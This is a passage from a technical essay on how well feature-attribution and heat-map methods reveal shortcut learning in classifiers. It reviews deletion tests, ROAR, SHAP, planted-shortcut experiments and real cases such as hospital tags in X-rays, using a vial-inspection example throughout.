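With the older versions, the result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.963 after full scrambling, which looks like a clear failure, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a variant of LRP ranked pixels almost exactly as before after the last three layers were randomized, while SSIM fell to about 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of criticism by Binder and colleagues.

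*GeoXplain* (2026), which applied the test to a weather model, treats a pass as necessary but not as proof of scientific validity. That seems right for vials too, because a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A map that marked only the particle could pass even if the network also relied on the line, as long as scrambling the weights changed the map.

### Deleting the top features

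A deletion test keeps the model and changes the input. The engineer removes the feature with the highest score, runs the model again, and repeats with the next highest. The faster the output falls, the better the attribution is supposed to be. For the contaminated vial from line B, removing a feature means changing "particle" to "no particle" or "line B" to "line A".

| Attribution | Removed first | Score after first removal | Score after both |
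|---|---|---|---|
| Particle 0.45, line 0.35 | Particle | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Particle 0.80, line 0 | Particle | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Particle 0.35, line 0.45 | Line | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The test catches the third attribution, which has the features in the wrong order. But it uses only the order of the scores, so it can't distinguish the first attribution from the second, which gets the best possible result even though it hides the shortcut completely.

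Deletion tests can also contradict the scrambling test. Binder and colleagues replaced patches of photographs with blurred copies, starting with the highest-ranked areas. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although they had done worse when the researchers scrambled the weights. The two tests can be wrong for different reasons, so the conflict alone doesn't show which methods to trust.

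The main weakness of deletion, which LIME shares, is that the model's score may fall because the altered picture is unlike the training data rather than because the covered area mattered.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The altered pictures still contained most of the useful information, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on pictures like them.

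Their solution, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion.

The retrained networks can learn to ignore the flat colour, so a fall in accuracy should mean that information has been lost. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They ranked the 12 useless features first, the worst possible order. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

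On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels and no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did worse than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

This is strong evidence that those rankings don't find the pixels whose loss removes the most information from the data. It is weaker evidence that they misdescribe the original network, because ROAR tests newly trained ones. Suppose again that line B always uses camera 2, and that the plant's model relies on the line. A faithful attribution ranks the line high. After the engineer deletes it, a new model can learn to use the camera and be just as accurate, so the faithful attribution scores poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues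 acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more a measure of the key features in the dataset than of a particular model.

ROAR also favours blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. If a map marks scattered pixels, the new network can fill the gaps from their neighbours, whereas removing the pixels marked by a smooth map removes whole objects. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on small photographs did not drop until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better. The researchers suspected that this was because its maps are smooth, and when they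 smoothed their own method's maps, its result rose to about the same level. A plant that used ROAR to choose a heat-map method might therefore pick one too coarse to show a small particle.

### LIME, SHAP and removing one word

Words are easier to delete than pixels, because a sentence missing a word is often still readable. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) compared four attribution methods on language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP on probabilities, KernelSHAP on log-odds, and single-word removal, which scores each word by how much the probability falls without it.

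The test used 60 sentence pairs and 40 invented notes on emergency patients. Delaunay deleted 1% to 50% of the words, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the fall in the predicted answer's probability. For KernelSHAP, the average fall was between 0.48 and 0.60 on the six decision models. The log-odds version came within 0.014 of KernelSHAP on each model. LIME did slightly better, and single-word removal clearly worse.

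For example, one note describes a 31-year-old man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, which are signs of a stroke. It also mentions that he wears reading glasses and came by ambulance at a relative's insistence. The model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. The top five words were as follows.

| Single-word removal | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
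| minutes (0.008) | droop (0.061) | slurred (0.154) | droop (1.091) |
| droop (0.007) | slurred (0.052) | ambulance (0.146) | slurred (1.071) |
| glasses (0.005) | sudden (0.032) | sudden (0.128) | sudden (1.013) |
| arrived (0.005) | speech (0.031) | emergency (0.124) | ambulance (0.888) |
| insistence (0.004) | ambulance (0.030) | droop (0.105) | emergency (0.834) |

Each stroke sign is enough on its own, so removing one changes almost nothing, as with the vial that had both a crack and a particle. The scores from single-word removal correctly measure the effect of removing one word, but they are a poor guide to what happens when several words are removed at once, as the other three methods do. In a further test with planted code words, where either of two words was enough, 64% of the top words from single-word removal were code words, compared with at least 97% for both versions of KernelSHAP.

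Yet on Tev1-0.8B, a small model that Delaunay examined in more detail, single-word removal agreed best with people. When the model chose between several answers about a pair of sentences, human annotators had highlighted 59% of the method's top words, compared with 57 to 58% for the other methods and 22% for random words. The lead is small, but choosing a method by how sensible its top words looked would have favored the least faithful one.

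A good deletion result also doesn't mean that the scores describe the model well. On yes-or-no questions about the sentence pairs, KernelSHAP's linear formula typically explained only about 3% of the variation in the probabilities. The ranking was useful, but adding up the scores barely helped predict what the model would do with a different set of words.

### Small changes to the input

A slight change to the input can change an attribution even when the prediction stays the same. The run-to-run differences described earlier, by contrast, arise with an identical input. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have deliberately altered inputs to produce arbitrary heat maps with negligible changes to the prediction. Such attacks look for the worst case, so they don't show how often a flickering lamp in a plant would have the same effect.

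Instability can come from a fault in the method, but it can also accurately reflect a sharp boundary in the model. Suppose the reject score is the larger of two readings, one from a glint on the glass and one from the code that line B prints. The glint's reading is 0.50, and the SHAP scores use a baseline of zero.

| Code's reading | Reject score | Gradient: glint | Gradient: code | SHAP: glint | SHAP: code |
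|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The gradient map shifts all of the credit from the glint to the code, and it is correct both times, because only the larger reading affects the score. The SHAP values hardly change. A reviewer would approve the model after seeing only the first gradient map, but report a problem after seeing only the second. A plant could find such cases by photographing the same vial several times and comparing the maps.

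Passing a stability test proves little by itself. A map that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable but contain no information about the model. A developer can also build a model so that its attributions hide a feature it uses.

### When methods disagree

Many data scientists check one explanation method against another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found disagreements. The interviewees compared which features came top, in what order and with what signs. They didn't expect the numbers to match, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. A simple measure of agreement on the top features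 is the share that two explanations have in common. If three of the top five match, the agreement is 0.6.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and several kinds of model, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

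One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and another in which it counted in the applicant's favour. They said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. They were choosing the explanation that made sense and then using it as evidence that the model made sense. If the model really did treat bankruptcy as favourable, the bank would have thrown away the explanation that revealed it.

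LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things about the same model. Treating their agreement as confirmation is the more dangerous mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a goal of training, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. A developer can therefore raise agreement without checking any of the explanations against what the model does.

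### Agreement without causal effect

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed directly tested whether agreement tracks causal effect. They split the internal signals of GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, into 32,768 patterns. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to use these patterns to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and explained the probes with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method.

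For a probe with a hidden layer, correlations between the three methods' rankings of 116 patterns ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then strengthened each pattern inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". The table shows how well the scores predicted these shifts, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

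| Method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Simpler gradient method | 0.20 | −0.03 |

None of the correlations with the direction of the effect differed significantly from zero. On a second probe, which was linear, the three methods gave identical scores, as they mathematically must. Those scores had a correlation of −0.05 with that direction.

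An important weakness of the study is that the scores explained the probes, but the effects came from GPT-2 itself. A faithful description of a probe can be a poor guide to the underlying model, so the results are weak evidence against SHAP. They are better evidence against relying on agreement between methods, because a reader could not have detected the mismatch from that agreement. Requiring several methods, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest, wouldn't help if all of them explained the wrong thing.

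Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that should move the sentiment in a known direction. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP scored a changed pattern above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The deletion did affect GPT-2, whose output moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many patterns, each changing too little to stand out. If image models behave the same way, a heat map will be least reliable for defects such as a missing stopper, where the reason to reject the vial is something absent from the picture.

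## Experiments with planted shortcuts

An engineer who puts a shortcut into the training data knows what a faithful heat map should show. Experiments of this kind have four steps:

1. **Plant.** Add a feature, such as a printed code, to the training pictures of one class.
2. **Confirm.** Train a model and check that its output depends on the code.
3. **Explain.** Compute attributions for this model and for a clean model that didn't learn the shortcut.
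4. **Score.** Measure how much of each attribution falls on the code.

The second step is easy to neglect, but it is needed because the model may have ignored the code and relied on particles instead. In that case, a heat map that doesn't highlight the code is correct. The clean model is also needed, because without it a method that highlights every code would get a perfect score.

### Confirming that the model uses the planted feature

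In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 100,000 pictures from ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A faithful attribution method should therefore give the objects much more credit in the object network than in the scene network.

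They then planted a shortcut by pasting a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest. They made ten versions of the data, adding dogs to one more kind of scene each time until all ten kinds had them. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every kind of scene had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Of the heat-map methods, Grad-CAM most closely followed this change in how much the network relied on the dog. Guided backpropagation always showed the dog's edges, whether or not the network relied on the dog.

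For another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog's pixels until adding the dog to a picture hardly changed a network's output. In over 80% of pictures, most methods still gave the dog's area much more credit than the same area without the dog. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. The pasted objects were a third to half the size of the picture, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse grid, so the result is weak evidence that Grad-CAM would do well on small particles.

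Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) criticised how Yang and Kim confirmed that a network relied on an object or background, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* A network may fail on a picture with a missing object or a grey background because it has never seen such a picture, and a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog.

Their own solution was to make the labels random. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, relabelled each photograph by the equivalent of a coin flip, and added an artefact to every picture with one of the labels. The birds now carried no information about the label, so a network that ignored the artefact could only guess, and its chance of getting at least 190 of 200 test pictures right was less than one in 10^43.

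The artefacts were a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of random pixels. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so they must have used the artefact. Zhou and colleagues then measured what share of each attribution, ignoring signs, fell within the area where the artefact could appear. This share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69%. A random map would have averaged 40%, because the area covered 40% of the picture on average.

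The results also depended on the artefact. SHAP's score for the watermark rose steadily as a network learned to use it, but most other combinations of method and artefact showed little or no clear trend. No method reliably found the less visible artefacts, which a reviewer most needs help finding.

A network can also treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other label. Zhou and colleagues found that the methods often detected a watermark's influence better when the watermark was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction. The vial model likewise accepts a contaminated vial from line A because the vial did not come from line B. If the model recognises line B by a printed code, a faithful heat map of the accepted vial would have to highlight the empty glass where the code would be.

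Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model, which involves training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the planned method highlights it. A factory could do this by adding a code to half of its vial pictures and assigning labels according to whether the code is present. If the method highlighted the code, that would be some evidence that it can find printed codes, but not that it can find a change in lighting. *AttributionLab* (2023) goes further by using fully synthetic settings. These make the right answer certain, but the paper acknowledges that they may look primitive next to real data and networks.

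### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

A reviewer who suspects a shortcut has an easier task than one who doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the two situations separately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and X-rays of hands, which doctors use to estimate a child's stage of development. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of each dataset, and trained a small network and a ResNet-50.

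To confirm that a network relied on the planted feature, they added the feature to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the shortcut's class. For a clean network, fewer than 10% could switch for each of the three features.

They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that marks only the planted feature. The table shows the average similarity, measured by SSIM. They treat values above 0.75 as high and values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak.

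| Method | Hands, tag: shortcut network | Hands, tag: clean network | Dogs, tag: shortcut network | Dogs, tag: clean network | Hands, blur: shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

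The maps mark the tag when the network relies on it, but they also mark it when a clean network sees a tagged picture. On the dog pictures, the two kinds of map are hard to tell apart. With plain gradients, the clean network's maps even came slightly closer to the ideal map of a shortcut than those of the network that relied on the tag. A reviewer who rejected every model whose heat map highlighted the tag would reject good models too. The maps hardly showed the blur, although the networks relied on it.

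Adebayo and colleagues imitated a reviewer who doesn't know about the shortcut by comparing shortcut and clean networks on pictures without the planted feature. For the hand X-rays with the tag as the shortcut, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that such maps would not alert anyone to the shortcut. The lower figures show that the maps did differ, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two clean networks differ. Still, a reviewer has only one model to look at, and nothing in a picture without a tag would suggest that tags are the problem.

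Attributions work best for shortcuts that we could find without them. According to Adebayo and colleagues, to confirm a suspected shortcut with attributions, someone has to choose pictures that contain it and explain the output for the class it is tied to. Anyone who knows enough to do this can also run a more direct test by adding the shortcut, such as a tag, to ordinary X-rays and counting how many predictions change.

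In a review like the one in Annex 22, the reviewer usually starts without suspecting a particular shortcut. If a scratch on the lens appears in 1% of the test pictures, a random sample of 50 heat maps has a 61% chance of not including the scratch, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Even if the sample includes the scratch, the heat map still has to highlight it, and the reviewer has to realise that it isn't a defect in the glass.

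However, the test with untagged pictures is harder than many real reviews, because a strong shortcut is usually common in one class. Every training X-ray of a child before puberty had the tag, so a reviewer with test pictures from the same source would have seen it repeatedly in that class. Reviewers are most likely to miss shortcuts that are rare, invisible to people, or easily mistaken for a good reason.

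### Looking for patterns across many maps

Several later papers try to find unknown shortcuts by having software compare many explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares models with and without such shortcuts and argues that some explanation methods may detect them after all. This suggests that the explanations contain useful information, but a plant with only its own model can't make the same comparison.

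*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that needs only one model. The method divides each picture into segments, such as a dog's face or a watermark, and records each segment's average attribution in a table. A reviewer can see which kinds of segment have high attribution across the dataset. In tests that included a synthetic dataset with planted shortcuts, the method worked even when a shortcut appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures.

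This is one of the more encouraging results with a planted shortcut, because a table is much easier to search than thousands of heat maps. But the software has to mark the shortcut as a separate segment. When Adebayo and colleagues tried segmentation on their own pictures, it separated the tag in only 25% of cases and didn't work for stripes or blur.

Even experts can't see some shortcuts. Networks can tell a person's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that make this possible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) therefore replaces visual inspection with correlations between attributions. These are meant to locate the areas where a model may be using a sensitive attribute such as sex, but someone still has to choose which attribute to test.

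Auditors also need to check whether the model relies on the areas they find. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tests this by intervening on trained networks, for instance by masking the marked areas and measuring the effect on performance. It also warns that earlier audits can miss shortcuts that change position or appear only in some groups of pictures.

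### Do heat maps just mark what stands out?

The false alarms on clean networks might occur simply because a tag is conspicuous and heat maps highlight conspicuous things. Clark and colleagues tested this in the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs described earlier. They used 9,600 pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. The watermark was a pale, translucent Q-shaped logo with a line of text that together covered about 12% of the picture. Results were similar whether it appeared in a fixed place near the top or in random places.

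For each of the three groups, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five data splits and five random starting points. They then explained the networks' predictions for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average attribution per watermark pixel, ignoring signs, by the average over the whole picture, so a value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice the average. The table shows the results for dog pictures with the watermark in its fixed place.

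| Method | Watermark was a shortcut | Watermark was equally common on cats and dogs | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

The watermark received the most credit in networks trained on images without watermarks. For comparison, an edge detector scored 1.58 and the brightness of the picture scored 1.39. The experiment didn't include untrained networks, so these are the only two comparisons that didn't involve training.

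Clark and colleagues also calculated that 45 to 67% of the variation in these scores was explained by whether the test picture had a watermark, and only 2 to 3% by whether the watermark had been a shortcut or equally common on both animals. They conclude that the attributions mainly reflect how much a feature stands out, rather than whether it is informative.

The 2 to 3% figure somewhat understates the shortcut's effect because it includes pictures without a watermark, where we would expect little difference between the networks. For watermarked dog pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply about 12% for integrated gradients. That is still too little for a reviewer to tell from one heat map which kind of network produced it.

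In a further test, Clark and colleagues changed only how the computer stored the pictures, using 0 for white and 1 for black instead of the usual reverse. The networks performed about as well as before, but GradientSHAP and LRP with the epsilon rule now gave the watermarked area less credit when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for the two groups of networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the area more credit when the watermark was present.

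The baseline probably explains much of this reversal for GradientSHAP and integrated gradients. It was all zeros, which is black in the normal encoding and white in the swapped one. A pale watermark is far from black but close to white, and both methods multiply by the distance from the baseline. A different baseline might have given better results, but the experiment used the software's default settings, as many reviewers would.

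The same pattern appeared when the shortcut was the lightness of the whole picture. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.97 while the shortcut held, but 0.64 when lightness no longer differed between the classes, where guessing would give 0.5. Four of the five methods gave lightness more credit the brighter the test picture was, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, correctly gave lightness extra credit in dark and bright pictures only when the network had learned the shortcut.

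The experiment covered only small convolutional networks and didn't test LIME, KernelSHAP or Grad-CAM. Some of the credit assigned to the watermark in the clean networks may have been faithful, because the watermark slightly reduced their performance. In the group where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, it may have been a suppressor. Ignoring the signs of the attributions also discarded information that might have helped, such as whether the watermark consistently pushed the output towards "dog".

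Other experiments suggest that some attributions do respond to what a network has learned. Yang and Kim's pasted dogs were equally conspicuous in every version of their data, but Grad-CAM assigned them less importance when the network depended on them less. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to varying shares of the training pictures in one class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The share of the attribution on the patch rose as the patch became more common. That method traces a prediction back to areas of the training pictures, so the result doesn't directly apply to SHAP or ordinary heat maps.

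A highlighted watermark therefore seems to be weak evidence that a model has learned a shortcut, at least with the methods and settings that Clark and colleagues tested. An experiment that plants a bright, sharp-edged feature and has no clean model for comparison may also make an explanation method look better than it is.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

If attributions can show that a model uses a shortcut, engineers might use them during training to discourage it. Ross and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

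loss = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here n is a training example, k a class and i a feature. The first term rewards right answers, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the model's probability for the class. The second term penalizes wrong reasons. An expert sets A to 1 for each forbidden feature and 0 elsewhere, and the penalty grows with the square of the gradient with respect to the forbidden features. The third term keeps the model's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

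A simpler version penalises the gradient of the vial model's score directly. If we treat the line as a number, its gradient is 0.20 for a clean vial and 0.50 for a contaminated one. Squaring these gives penalties of 0.04 and 0.25. The safe model does not use the line, so its penalty is zero.

On the handwritten digits with grey squares, the penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to about what the same network reached when trained without the squares. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues joined measurements of flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they trained it with the penalty, its accuracy was almost the same with and without those measurements.

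Before the researchers applied the penalty, plain gradients showed that the network relied on the flowers. LIME missed this shortcut, which the researchers had confirmed, and identified only one feature as important, a tumour measurement.

The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose by the usual check of accuracy on held-out pictures, because those pictures contain the shortcut too. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size.

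They also proposed a version of the method for shortcuts that nobody has identified. It trains one model, then trains another that is penalized for relying on the features with the largest gradients in the first. On the digits, the second network regained normal accuracy although nobody had marked the squares as a shortcut. Some later networks used the squares again, so an expert still has to decide which model relies on the most appropriate features.

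### Whether a clean attribution means a clean model

Ross and colleagues had good evidence that the penalty worked, because they tested the networks on digits with random shades of grey and on data without the flowers. The gradients alone would not have been enough, since the penalty measures them only at the training examples, and a model can have a gradient of zero there and still rely on the shortcut.

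Suppose a model measures how dark the code on a vial is, from 0 for no code to 1 for a printed one. The code adds nothing to the reject score when this value is below 0.4 and adds 0.50 when it is above 0.6, with a linear rise in between. Every training picture has a value of exactly 0 or 1, where the curve is flat and the gradient is zero. The model therefore incurs no gradient penalty, and its gradient maps don't highlight the code, even though removing a printed code lowers the score by 0.50. Integrated gradients would attribute the full 0.50 to the code if the baseline were a picture of the same vial without it.

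*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) raises a related objection, that gradients can be unstable and easy to manipulate, so a penalty at single points may not reliably suppress a shortcut. Gradient maps are also much weaker evidence about a model's reasons once training has rewarded the model for producing clean ones. A reviewer would need to know from the record that the plant had trained the model this way.

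Some penalties can also weaken the model's use of good evidence. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) analyses one called EYE. For a linear model with a shortcut weight u and a proper weight c, the penalty is

λ × (|u| + √(u² + c²))

Even if the model ignores the shortcut, so that u is zero, the penalty is still λ × |c|, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the proper weight. If the weight for a particle fell from 0.60 to 0.30, the penalty would halve, and the model might start to miss contaminated vials from both lines. The attribution would still look perfect, with all of the credit on the particle and none on the line.

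A plant that uses such a penalty should therefore check both that the line no longer affects the score and that adding a particle still raises it enough to reject the vial.

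## Shortcuts found in real models

In the best-known cases of shortcut learning, the shortcut was already in the data without anyone having planted it. The models scored well on ordinary tests, and the shortcut went unnoticed until somebody looked more closely. For each case, we need to separate what an attribution suggested from the evidence that later confirmed it.

### The tag on the horse pictures

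Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a deep neural network and an older type of classifier that uses statistics called Fisher vectors. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very accurately. For some of the same pictures, however, LRP heat maps highlighted the horse and rider for the network but the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag, for the older model. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

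The heat maps only suggested that the older model used the tag, but two edits to the pictures confirmed it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the older model's decision considerably but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

The edits matter because a bright corner in a map was weak evidence of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings in their experiment with cats and dogs, and the maps highlighted the watermark whether or not it had been a shortcut. The comparison with the network is somewhat better evidence, since the network's maps concentrated on the horse even though the tag was just as conspicuous. But LRP uses different rules for different kinds of model, which could also explain the difference.

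Lapuschkin and colleagues then automated the search with a method called SpRAy. It computes a heat map for every picture of a class and groups similar maps, so a person can look at a few examples from each group. For the older model's horse pictures, it found four groups: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in upright pictures, and a tag in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position differed between formats. A shortcut that always appears in the same place, such as a scratch on a camera lens, should be fairly easy to find this way, but one that moves around may be harder.

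SpRAy also revealed that the neural network had learned to use the padding around pictures to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the borders of the others, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

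### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Their X-rays with COVID-19 usually came from one source and those without it from another, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data combined in this way. They used 408 X-rays with COVID-19, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 without it from a single American hospital. The networks scored highly on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on new X-rays from the same source but poorly on those from elsewhere, even though all the Spanish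 X-rays came from one region.

The first sign of trouble was a poor score, and the heat maps then suggested causes. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the image borders, the shoulders, or the letters that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right. These letters looked different in the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between a picture with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first picture and rose by 13.85 for the second, which multiplied the second picture's odds by about a million. Any pasted patch might disturb a network, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first picture's score as much, and the published p-value implies that only four raised the second picture's score more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of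 a picture without COVID-19 raised its log-odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all random patches did.

Some shortcuts affect the whole picture, so a heat map can hardly reveal them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether models designed to detect one kind of shortcut could separate pictures with COVID-19 from those without. In COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the models could do this using differences in sharpness and contrast. The paper found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

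Two years earlier, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had found a similar problem in pneumonia models. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Each score below is again the chance that the model ranks a random pair of X-rays correctly.

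| Test pictures | Score |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |
| Both together, ranked by hospital alone | 0.861 |

The combined score is higher than either hospital's own score because many of the pairs contain one picture from each hospital. Ranking the Mount Sinai picture higher is usually correct in those pairs, whatever the lungs look like. The last row shows the score of a model that ignores the X-ray and ranks pictures only by hospital.

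Heat maps played only a small part in this discovery. They were made for a separate network that was trained to name the hospital and did so correctly for over 99.9% of the pictures from these two hospitals. The maps highlighted a metal token that marks left or right, but the token wasn't necessary for identifying the hospital. In an average NIH picture, about 36 of 49 areas were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia model could therefore identify the hospital from the lungs, and its heat map would look sensible to a doctor.

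Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in disease rates caused the problem by retraining the network on five sets of 20,000 patients. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the rates at the two hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Score at these hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
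| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network that scored best on images from its training hospitals scored worst on images from Indiana. When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict it, and the gap between the two scores almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

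### Models trained without labels

Many image models learn from large collections of pictures without labels for any particular task, and other people then build classifiers on top of these models. A shortcut in the original model can spread to all of these classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used versions of LRP to look for such shortcuts.

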